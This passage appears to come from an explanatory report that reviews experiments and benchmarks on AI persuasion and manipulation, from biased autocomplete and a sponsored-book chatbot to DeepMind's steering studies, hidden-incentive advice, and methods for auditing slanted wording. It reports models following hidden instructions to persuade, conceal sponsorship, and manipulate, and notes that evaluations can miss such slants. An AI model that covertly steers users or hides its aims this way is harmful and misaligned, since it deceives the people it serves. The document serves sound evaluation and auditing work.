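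The assistant always suggested neutral phrases for John. For Jennifer, a third of the participants got neutral phrases, a third got stereotypically feminine ones ("friendly and approachable") and a third got stereotypically masculine ones ("confident in financial analysis"). The assistant matched the tone of the sentence, so some suggestions were critical, such as "indecisive under pressure" in the feminine list and "takes charge too much" in the masculine list.

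People accepted 73% of the suggestions they saw for Jennifer, and the assistant's words made up 39% of what they wrote about her. Those who saw masculine suggestions rated her as less warm and less friendly than the control group did, by 0.39 and 0.30 points respectively on a seven-point scale that compared her with John. Ratings of her technical skill rose by 0.22 points, just short of statistical significance, and ratings of her leadership, experience and confidence barely changed.

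The results for choices between the candidates were also mixed. In the masculine group, 98 people said they would trust Jennifer to lead a difficult project, compared with 75 in the feminine group, but the masculine group did not differ reliably from the control group. Jennifer was given the job by 44% of the masculine group, 41% of the control group and 39% of the feminine group, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

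Salaries are the result that Liu and colleagues stress most. They report that masculine suggestions eliminated the pay gap between the candidates.

| Suggestions for Jennifer | Jennifer's mean offer | John's mean offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 (p = 0.002) |
| Feminine | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 (p = 0.025) |
| Masculine | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 (p = 0.28) |

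A gap that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the two gaps differ. The reported test statistics imply a standard error of about $310 for the neutral gap and $330 for the masculine one. The difference between the gaps is $628, with a standard error of about $450. That is 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The suggestions may have narrowed the gap, but the data are too noisy to establish that.

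However, fewer people chose Jennifer as the candidate they would enjoy working with after masculine suggestions (126) than in the control group (149), with roughly 223 people in each group. The researchers see a possible sign of backlash, the tendency to dislike women who break with expectations of warmth. But the masculine phrases included criticisms such as "less approachable in group settings", and someone who has just written that about a colleague has an ordinary reason not to look forward to working with her. To separate backlash from this explanation, an experiment would have to give John the same phrases and see whether people liked him less as well.

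Trait words make association hard to isolate because they are also claims. "Confident" is a pleasant word, but it is also a reason to hire an analyst. The researchers altered the reference letter given to the assistant to strengthen the slant of its suggestions, so participants received descriptions of Jennifer that went beyond the résumé they had read. Their finished texts stayed on the screen while they rated her, which may have encouraged them to treat those descriptions as their own notes. The amount of suggested text that a participant accepted did not predict the salary or the hiring decision.

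### Autocomplete that takes sides

Other experiments have used writing assistants that suggest whole opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to argue for one side. Members of the same team ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026).

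In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested continuations of about 24 words, all favouring the tests. Writers could accept a suggestion with the tab key. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion on testing and on other subjects, which were included to disguise the experiment's purpose. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a shift of almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a scale from 1 to 5.

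The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's views before and after the experiment. Those who wrote with the assistant moved towards the position its suggestions supported, while those who wrote alone did not. About three-quarters of the people who had received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

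The first experiment included a third group to test whether opinions had shifted simply because people learned new arguments. This group read the assistant's arguments as a plain list and then wrote without help. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that their opinions moved less than those of people who saw the same case phrase by phrase in autocomplete suggestions. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the added information does not fully explain the influence.

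The list is a valuable control, and few studies of AI persuasion have anything like it. It holds the arguments roughly constant, but not how much attention people give them. A reader can skim a list in a few seconds, while autocomplete suggestions appear repeatedly in the middle of a writer's sentences, when she is looking for something to say. If the list group had studied the arguments for as long, or seen them as often, the difference might have been smaller.

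Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. This seems to rule out the simplest kind of self-persuasion, in which people adopt a view because they accepted it into their essay. But people sorted themselves into this group, so it isn't a random sample. Some may have declined every suggestion because they disagreed, or because they already held the suggested view and preferred their own wording. The second experiment helps with this problem because it also recorded earlier opinions, so a person who agreed from the start would show no change. People could also decline a suggestion and then type the same idea in their own words.

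*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, gives a plausible account of how someone could reject the assistant's wording but still follow the direction of its suggestions. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they would consider. Suggestions that appeared while someone was still working out what to say influenced which thoughts felt natural to pursue next. The study did not test this causally.

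Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism and listed three possibilities. The first is cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their opinion to fit what they have written. The second is self-perception, in which they infer their opinion from their own essay. The third is biased scanning, in which one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The first two depend on what a person wrote, but biased scanning needs only exposure to the AI's suggestions, so it fits the participants who accepted none of them. It also resembles the shift in weights that political scientists use to explain emphasis framing.

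None of the three is association by pairing. Science News quotes a suggestion that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which is a legal argument. Repeating the same position across suggestions may have made it seem somewhat truer, and the suggestions may have been pleasantly worded, but the experiments did not vary repetition or wording separately. On the available evidence, people's own reasoning from one-sided arguments explains the results better than any transfer of feeling.

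The failed warnings also suggest that arguments, rather than passing feelings, changed people's opinions. The researchers told some people before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased, but neither message reduced the shift. If people had been mistaking a passing feeling for an opinion, naming its source might have helped, as asking about the weather did in Schwarz and Clore's study. A warning about bias doesn't refute the assistant's arguments, so a participant can still think that the Eighth Amendment argument is a good one, and she might be right. She also can't easily supply the arguments that the assistant left out.

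### A shopping assistant with products to promote

The largest effect in this group of studies comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the experiment, 2,012 regular eBook readers picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. For each person, the software marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books shown. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five language models that were current in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

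The sponsored books were marked at random, so they were no better than the rest on average. People choosing at random among the books they saw would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time, which gives a baseline for the main result.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
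| Chat, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The instruction to persuade accounts for the rise from 26.8% to 61.2%, and results did not differ reliably between the five models. The labels lowered the figure by 5.7 points, which was not significant. That comparison is a little weaker because the researchers recruited the labelled group about three weeks after the unlabelled one, instead of assigning people to the two groups at the same time.

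To score detection, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. In the group facing open persuasion, 22.3% reported a bias, and on average about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the score of 17.9%. The labelled group's score of 35.1% is surprisingly low, given that labels identified the promoted books throughout. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias. Either way, a low score doesn't prove that a person missed what was on the screen.

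Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, so people who had been persuaded to choose a book valued it about as much as anyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, participants could decide again. The share keeping the book fell by 5 points from about 35%, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The rest still kept it, perhaps because the assistant had given them good reasons or simply because they still wanted the book.

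The researchers also had three language models label every book description for six ways of promoting a book and five ways of disparaging one, and counted a tactic only if all three models agreed. In the group facing open persuasion, the assistant used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. It tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. It hedged its descriptions of non-sponsored books with caveats and warnings 55 points more often, and kept them flat and minimal 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

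Praise was nearly universal and did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice, but hedging about rivals did. With the other tactics held equal, a conversation was about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice if the assistant hedged about all the rivals and never about the sponsored book than if it treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for thin descriptions of rivals and 12 points for appeals to personal taste.

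The data can't show whether praise has little effect, even though belittling the competition appears to work. Nearly every sponsored book was praised, which left hardly any unpraised ones to compare, so the analysis couldn't have detected even a large effect of praise. The comparison with neutral descriptions can't isolate the effect of praise either, because the instruction to persuade brought in praise, hedging and all the other tactics together.

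The second half is uncertain for a different reason. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but the model chose its tactics in response to what the reader said. Suppose the sponsored book suits the reader in 500 of 1,000 conversations. In those conversations, hedging about the rivals is easy, so the model does it 80% of the time, and 80% of readers choose the sponsored book whether or not the model hedges. In the other 500, the model hedges 20% of the time, and 30% of readers choose the sponsored book, again regardless of hedging. Readers would then choose the sponsored book more often in conversations where the model hedged, even though hedging had no effect.

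| | Conversations | Sponsored choices | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hedged about rivals | 400 suitable + 100 unsuitable | 320 + 30 | 70% |
| Model did not hedge | 100 suitable + 400 unsuitable | 80 + 120 | 40% |

An analyst who couldn't see how well the books suited their readers would find a 30-point advantage for hedging. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their figures as associations. They also found that differences in tactics could statistically account for 57% of the gap between open and concealed persuasion, but that calculation relies on the same coefficients. Researchers would have to make the model hedge in randomly chosen conversations to learn what hedging does.

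This experiment is strong evidence of persuasion but mixed evidence of association. An assistant that says "you liked slow mysteries, and this is one" has given a reason, while one that calls a book "unforgettable" without any basis has attached a pleasant word to a title. The 61.2% combines the two, along with a small number of outright false claims.

### Attempts to vary the frame

Two projects tried to change the framing while keeping the facts fixed. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed military spending with one of three chatbots. One favoured a smaller budget, one favoured a larger budget, and one stayed neutral. Participants rated their preference before and after the discussion, from 1 (cut substantially) to 8 (increase substantially).

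The average fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that favoured cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral one and rose by 0.18 with the one that favoured increases. Only the pro-increase chatbot's effect differed reliably from the neutral one's, by 0.43 points (a d of about 0.4). The fall in the pro-cuts group was significant, but the neutral group's average fell by more than half as much. Without the neutral group, the pro-cuts chatbot would have appeared to persuade people to support cuts.

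Wise and colleagues say that framing alone was enough to change preferences, but their instructions to the chatbots make this hard to accept. They told both partisan chatbots to convince the user "persuasively" as well as to appeal to fiscal conservatism, and told the neutral one to avoid persuading. The chatbots could also choose which considerations to raise, such as schools or economic stability. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of framing from the effect of other attempts to persuade.

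The researchers also report that chatbots backfired on people with opposing values, but the difference is too small to support this claim. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the pro-cuts chatbot, 12 ended up wanting more spending than before, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or did not complete the required conversation, and those who found a chatbot annoying may have been more likely to leave.

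De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, took more care to keep the content fixed. A language model rewrote nearly 192,000 factual claims in five styles, and a second model checked that each version still made the same assertion and rejected about 8%. For the claim that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, the version meant to be prestigious called him "a renowned blues guitarist", and the authoritative version credited the claim to a recognised authority.

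The researchers collected 2,400 judgements of whether claims were true, half on true claims and half on false ones. The style affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones (p = 0.23). People who said they knew the topic well accepted false claims in the emotional and prestigious styles more than half the time. They also did so when false claims kept their original, plain wording, so this can't all be due to the framing.

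Some of these styles come close to a pure pairing. Being "renowned" has no bearing on where someone was born, so if the word makes the birthplace more believable, it does so without giving a reason. Citing an unnamed authority is different, since people have some grounds for trusting authorities. The experiment measured belief, though, and someone can come to believe that Vaughan was born in Dallas without liking either any better.

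The position of AI-written text may also affect attitudes. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that people who saw AI-written summaries stressing either the benefits or the harms of something moved towards that side, compared with people who saw no summary. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but had no greater effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Although position adds no reasons, the difference probably doesn't come from presentation alone. The most likely explanation is that more people read the summaries at the top, and so read their account of the benefits or harms.

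### Verdicts without reasons

An AI system can also change people's judgements by giving an answer without an argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and decided whether the group was more happy or more sad. They then saw the answer of an algorithm that had become biased through training on slightly biased human judgements. Participants could then change their own answer, and did so on about 33% of the trials in which the algorithm's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of those in which it matched.

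*Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* describes a similar effect on impressions of people. Viewers watched videos of a person alongside an AI system's estimates of that person's emotions. They formed a better impression of the person when the system skewed its estimates to be more positive, and a worse one when it skewed them to be more negative.

Both systems may have changed attitudes by means other than association, even though neither offered reasons. Participants in the first experiment had heard that the algorithm was trained for the task, so they could reasonably treat its answer as expert testimony and give it some weight. The same applies to an assistant that says "Tarn is a good scheme" without giving reasons. A test that counts every change without an argument as associative influence would include people who took the assistant's word for it.

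### Pairing on its own

None of these experiments varied pairing alone in a conversation with an AI system. The picture studies changed one thing at a time, but the pictures carried information about who does which job, and the studies involved no conversation. The reworded claims were the closest test using text, but they were single sentences that people judged as true or false. In the conversations, any warmth the assistant showed was mixed with arguments, omissions or advice.

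Therefore, none of these experiments directly tested a message like the lakeside one about Tarn. Any guess at its effect would have to rely on the experiments with invented words in short passages, whose readers were studying for a test. The experiments don't show whether an assistant's small talk would affect someone planning her weekend as much.

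## How current evaluations test AI models for manipulation

AI developers and academic researchers already test models for manipulation, but nobody designed these tests for messages like the lakeside one. Some tests measure how talking to a model affects people. Others score only what the model writes, which is much cheaper but doesn't measure the effect on people.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

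Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Each participant began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, the opinion was about a national proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they stated a preference between two supplements, one more effective and the other less risky.

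About a third of the participants then read cards that argued for one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which followed hidden instructions to argue for one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the instructions also told the model to use manipulative cues, while in the "non-explicit steering" condition they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

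Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake bonus money on the investments they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask for a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. At the end, participants learned that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

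The researchers counted people who passed a cut-off instead of averaging the movement on the scale. People who had started on the opposite side from the cards or the model had to cross the midpoint. The others had to move at least halfway from their first answer to the favoured end, for example from 60 to 80. These cut-offs are crude, since a move from 52 to 48 counts as changing sides but a move from 95 to 55 does not.

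The percentages below come from the researchers' counts. Each cell gives the result for the cards, then non-explicit steering, then explicit steering.

| Result | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 31%, 46%, 49% | 35%, 62%, 65% | 46%, 41%, 55% |
| Strengthened their existing view | 47%, 55%, 56% | 17%, 42%, 49% | 58%, 50%, 59% |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 34%, 39%, 40% | 17%, 19%, 20% | 20%, 21%, 21% |
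| Gave up or staked bonus money | 12%, 15%, 15% | 52%, 60%, 62% | 10%, 10%, 11% |

The model changed far more minds than the cards did in finance, somewhat more in public policy, and only a few more, if any, in health. Under non-explicit steering, it did worse than the health cards at strengthening people's views. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the policy or finance cards. Efficacy is relative to a comparison group, so a model can get a low score because the cards were persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

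Effects on behaviour were smaller. Both kinds of steering increased petition signing and investment of the bonus, but neither had a reliable effect on donations, requests for advice or supplement trials. Results in India differed reliably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

### More manipulative cues, similar results

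To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the share of people who changed sides on policy was nearly the same, at 49% and 46%. The researchers concluded that how often a model uses manipulative cues (propensity) does not consistently predict how well it changes people's minds (efficacy).

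The extra cues could still have had an effect large enough to matter that the study missed, since a rough 95% interval for the difference between 49% and 46% runs from −3 to 10 points. In finance and health, explicit steering beat non-explicit steering on three of the four measures of belief. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so nobody knows how much more often the model used them in the other two subjects.

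Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations. People changed their beliefs less often when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it had maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. The model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, so we can't conclude that fear backfires. The same problem affects the tactics Salvi and colleagues counted in their shopping assistant.

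The cue counts are uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judging model and −0.05 with ordinary raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People who disagree about whether a sentence appeals to fear will probably disagree even more about whether its tone is suspiciously warm.

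### Why efficacy includes honest argument

Under non-explicit steering, about 91% of the model's policy replies contained none of the eight cues, but the model still changed more minds than the cards did. It probably did so by arguing well, since it could answer a participant's objections, which a card can't do, and had at least five turns to add new points. This is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

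None of the nine studies compared the same arguments with and without the cues, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of manipulation.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In the Google DeepMind studies, the model's hidden goal was to win participants over to one side of a policy, investment or health question. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) examines assistants that give everyday advice while secretly serving another purpose. In an experiment based on the paper's PUPPET framework, 1,035 people in the US and the UK each chose a practical question about a topic such as work, money or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges.

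For about two-thirds of participants, hidden instructions gave the model an incentive. The harmful incentives included getting people to spend money, reveal personal details or rely more on the assistant. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as pointing out cheaper options. In half the groups, the model also had a profile of the participant. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a statement related to the incentive on a scale from 0 to 100.

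People whose assistant had a harmful incentive moved about 10 points in the direction it favoured. Those whose assistant had a prosocial incentive did not move reliably in the favoured direction, and people in the control groups shifted by 1.4 points on average. The harmful and control groups differed by an effect size (d) of about 0.4. Access to a personal profile made no detectable difference.

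The paper also compares all the incentive groups with the controls, and reports average shifts of 5.8 and 1.4 points (d = 0.20). But combining the separate groups' averages gives a shift of about 4.2 points for the incentive groups. Reversing the sign of the prosocial results gives 5.8, so the paper seems to have counted movement away from a prosocial goal as movement towards it. The comparison between harmful incentives and controls does not have this problem.

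Shen and colleagues point out that prosocial incentives often pushed people towards views they already held. Someone who starts at 85 out of 100 on the value of privacy can rise by only 15 points but can fall by 85. A larger shift after harmful advice would therefore not necessarily show that it is more persuasive than good advice.

Shen and colleagues' experiment, like Google DeepMind's, does not isolate the effect of association, because a hidden incentive to sell something can change the reasons an assistant gives, the facts it leaves out and the warmth of its language all at once. It also measured beliefs in a single session and did not check whether anyone acted on them.

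One study tested whether software could tell from a conversation how far a person's belief had moved. Several existing methods for detecting manipulation did not correlate well with the actual changes. Four language models did better when asked to predict the person's belief rating after the conversation directly, with correlations of about 0.38 to 0.46. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people, so analyzing a transcript cannot replace asking the person.

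### Tests that score only the text

Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) involve no human participants. For example, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing where to put a pension. GPT-4o played the user in each four-turn conversation. Another version of GPT-4o then scored the models from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies, including flattery, faked authority and emotional blackmail. This judge also read the models' written reasoning, which the simulated user could not see.

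Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, had average manipulation scores above 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower than these four despite being one of the most capable models tested. Across 65 averages (one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario), higher manipulation scores were associated with lower resistance from the user, with a correlation of −0.89. A language model also played the user, so this result may be weak evidence about people.

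Simulated users may also change how a model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated people talk. Those differences could also let the model recognize that no real person is listening and behave worse as a result.

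Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2025), in *DarkPatterns-LLM*, tested whether models can recognise manipulation, which is a different skill from avoiding it. They wrote or collected 401 requests, each with a harmful reply and a safe one. Six models had to classify each harmful reply as safe or unsafe and identify the kind of harm it involved. The models were best at spotting physical danger (84% on average) and worst at spotting replies that undermine a person's autonomy (71%). Since they judged only the harmful replies, a model that labelled everything unsafe would have got every safe-or-unsafe classification right.

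*DarkBench* (2025) tests the outputs of 14 models for six "dark patterns", or design tricks that work against the user, including favouring the developer's own products.

### Whether a manipulative model is manipulative everywhere

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested whether manipulation is a stable trait, in which case one good benchmark might be enough to measure it. The study ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In a sales setting, the model answered five factual questions about a product that might have known defects. In a debate, it argued for a false claim in front of three AI jurors. In a village game, it decided how many tokens to contribute to a common pool. The study also varied what the instructions allowed, what the model stood to gain and how useful manipulation would be.

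They ranked the models from most to least manipulative in five of the settings, and compared each pair of rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models. Suppose six models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in one setting and 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 in another. Each model's rank differs by 1, so the squared differences add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 ≈ 0.83. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average.

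The correlation averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of settings. The highest was no more than 0.55, and the lowest was −0.60, between the debate and the village game.

With only six models, two unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, so the individual correlations mean little. The average is more informative. It fell within about 0.28 of zero, as it usually would if the rankings were all unrelated. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a strong common ranking, but a weak one remains possible.

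The settings also measure different things. A model gets a worse score in the village game just for keeping its tokens, and in the debate for changing the jurors' minds, so there is little reason to expect the most selfish player to be the best debater. Even so, the study is a reason not to treat a good score on one benchmark as evidence that a model won't manipulate people elsewhere.

### What developers report about their models

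Google DeepMind monitors its most capable models for harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names this as one of four main areas of severe risk, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists it under misuse. The threshold, which King describes as exploratory, covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company plans to extend its research to audio, video and images, where mood and background may matter more than in text.

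Anthropic has tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 can run an influence campaign. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, scored in the range associated with the company's second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautions that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to be informative.

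These thresholds are for serious misuse. An influence-campaign test measures how well a model can carry out a campaign when instructed to. A model could do badly on that test and still describe one water scheme more warmly than another in ordinary conversation.

### Would any of these tests notice a repeated pairing?

Suppose an assistant mentions a scheme called Tarn in 20 replies over a month, always alongside references to sunshine, music or fresh bread. It mentions a rival scheme, Velm, just as often, but in plain sentences. All of its factual statements are accurate.

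| Test | What it examines at once | What it would probably record |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, efficacy | One conversation, with ratings before and after | Any change in ratings during that conversation, but not what caused it |
| Akbulut and colleagues, cues | One reply | Nothing, since none of the eight cues is present |
| Shen and colleagues | One conversation of up to ten exchanges | Any change in the rated belief, but not what caused it |
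| Yue and colleagues | Four turns, plus the model's written reasoning | Little or nothing, unless the reasoning reveals a plan |
| Asif and colleagues | One reply, which another model classifies | Nothing about the assistant, since the replies are ready-made |
| Zaman and colleagues, sales | Answers to five factual questions | Nothing, since the answers are accurate |

Of the current evaluations, tests with human participants come closest to measuring attitude change by association, because they could detect the effect of a pairing even if nobody recognised the pairing. But they would miss an effect that built up over a month.

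A judge who reads one reply at a time can't detect repeated pairing. Suppose an unbiased assistant would put something pleasant beside a scheme's name half the time. One pleasant mention of Tarn would then be no evidence of a slant, but the chance of an unbiased assistant producing ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of 20 in a row is about 1 in a million. A test for repeated pairing therefore has to pool many replies about the same thing.

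### Counting the words near a name

In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) describes how a company might covertly make an assistant pair a favoured brand with words like "reliable". The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that any major provider does this, but such a slant should show up in a large enough sample of replies.

The simplest method is to collect the words within, say, five words of each name and average people's ratings of how pleasant those words are. Suppose a published list rates words from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), and the words near "Tarn" are "warm" (7), "fresh" (7), "music" (8) and "sunshine" (8). Their average is 7.5. If the words near "Velm" are "meeting" (5), "meter" (5), "form" (5) and "bill" (4), their average is 4.75, which is 2.75 points lower.

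A count like this can make obvious mistakes, such as scoring "Tarn prevents shortages" as unpleasant. The subject can also skew the count, because a scheme that the town discusses only during droughts will have gloomy words around it no matter who writes about it.

Swapping the names helps with the last problem. A tester can send the assistant the same prompts and the same facts about each scheme, but with "Tarn" and "Velm" exchanged, and check whether the pleasant words follow the name. Camargo proposes a similar check for brands, asking the assistant to compare A with B and then B with A, in case it prefers whichever comes first.

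### The word-embedding association test

Word lists also miss the negative tone of words like "cause", but word embeddings can capture it. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the words that tend to occur around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

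In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings to build a text version of the Implicit Association Test. For each target word *w*, it compares the average similarity to a set of pleasant words, *A*, with the average similarity to a set of unpleasant words, *B*:

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

It then compares two groups of targets, *X* and *Y*:

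effect size = (mean s in X − mean s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all the targets

Suppose each water scheme also has an app, called Tarnly or Velmly. The pleasant words are "sunshine" and "fresh", and the unpleasant ones are "rotten" and "failure". The invented cosines are:

| Target | sunshine | fresh | rotten | failure | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
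| Tarnly | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Velm | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Velmly | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The Tarn names average 0.25 and the Velm names average 0. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.16, so the effect size is 0.25/0.16, or about 1.6.

To check whether chance could explain the observed gap, the researcher divides the same targets into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. Four targets allow only six divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, and even a perfect separation can't be statistically significant. Eight targets in each group would allow 12,870 divisions, but few water schemes have eight names.

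The test also suits large groups of common words better than a single new product. To describe one assistant's habits, the researcher has to train the embedding on that assistant's own replies, and a name that appears in them only a few dozen times will get an unreliable vector.

Camargo suggests comparing each whole reply with two reference texts that frame the subject in opposite ways. If a reply has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with a text about protecting the reservoir and 0.48 with a text about the burden on families, its score is the difference, 0.14. An average well above zero over many replies would suggest a slant towards the reservoir. It would not show whether the slant came from tone or from choice of arguments, because a reply that gives three good reasons to protect the reservoir would also resemble the first text.

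### What word counts leave out

An effect size of 1.6 on the embedding test can't be compared with the much smaller values of Cohen's d found in experiments on people. Cohen's d divides by the spread between people, while the embedding test divides by the spread between words, so an assistant could have an effect size of 1.6 without changing anyone's opinion.

Word counts also don't show who read which replies. A slant that is obvious across 10,000 replies may not be noticeable in the six that a resident sees. The counts also don't show whether she paid attention, remembered the pairing or had already made up her mind, and the laboratory experiments suggest that all of these affect the result. She may also feel differently about the words than the average person does.

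Counting how often an assistant pairs a name with a pleasant word doesn't show whether it gave a reason for using that word. If the assistant often calls Tarn "fair" because four in five households would pay no more, the word summarises an argument. The count would be the same if the assistant used the word just as often without a reason.

### Whether the model or the system around it is slanted

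When an audit finds a slant, the model may not be the cause, so asking the developer to retrain it may not help. The company running the assistant a resident uses may add hidden instructions, supply documents for it to draw on or adjust the probabilities of particular words as it writes. Camargo shows that an auditor can't tell from the replies alone which of these is responsible.

Suppose a model continues the sentence "Tarn is" with "reliable" 20% of the time and "costly" 80% of the time. The operator wants 60% and 40%. Its software can multiply the first probability by 3 and the second by 0.5:

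0.2 × 3 = 0.6

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Suppose another company trains a model that produces "reliable" 60% of the time without any adjustment. The two assistants behave identically, so the auditor can't tell them apart by collecting more replies. The software can match any set of probabilities *Q* in the same way, as long as the original model gives some chance to every word that has a nonzero probability under *Q*. If *P*(w) is the original probability of a word, the software multiplies it by *Q*(w)/*P*(w) to get *Q*(w).

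An auditor therefore needs evidence besides the replies. The auditor can run the original model on the same prompts, and if it shows no slant, something the operator added is probably responsible. The auditor can also inspect the hidden instructions and the software. Camargo also suggests that operators could provide a cryptographically signed record of which model and settings produced a reply. This would establish what was running, but people would still have to decide whether the settings were acceptable.

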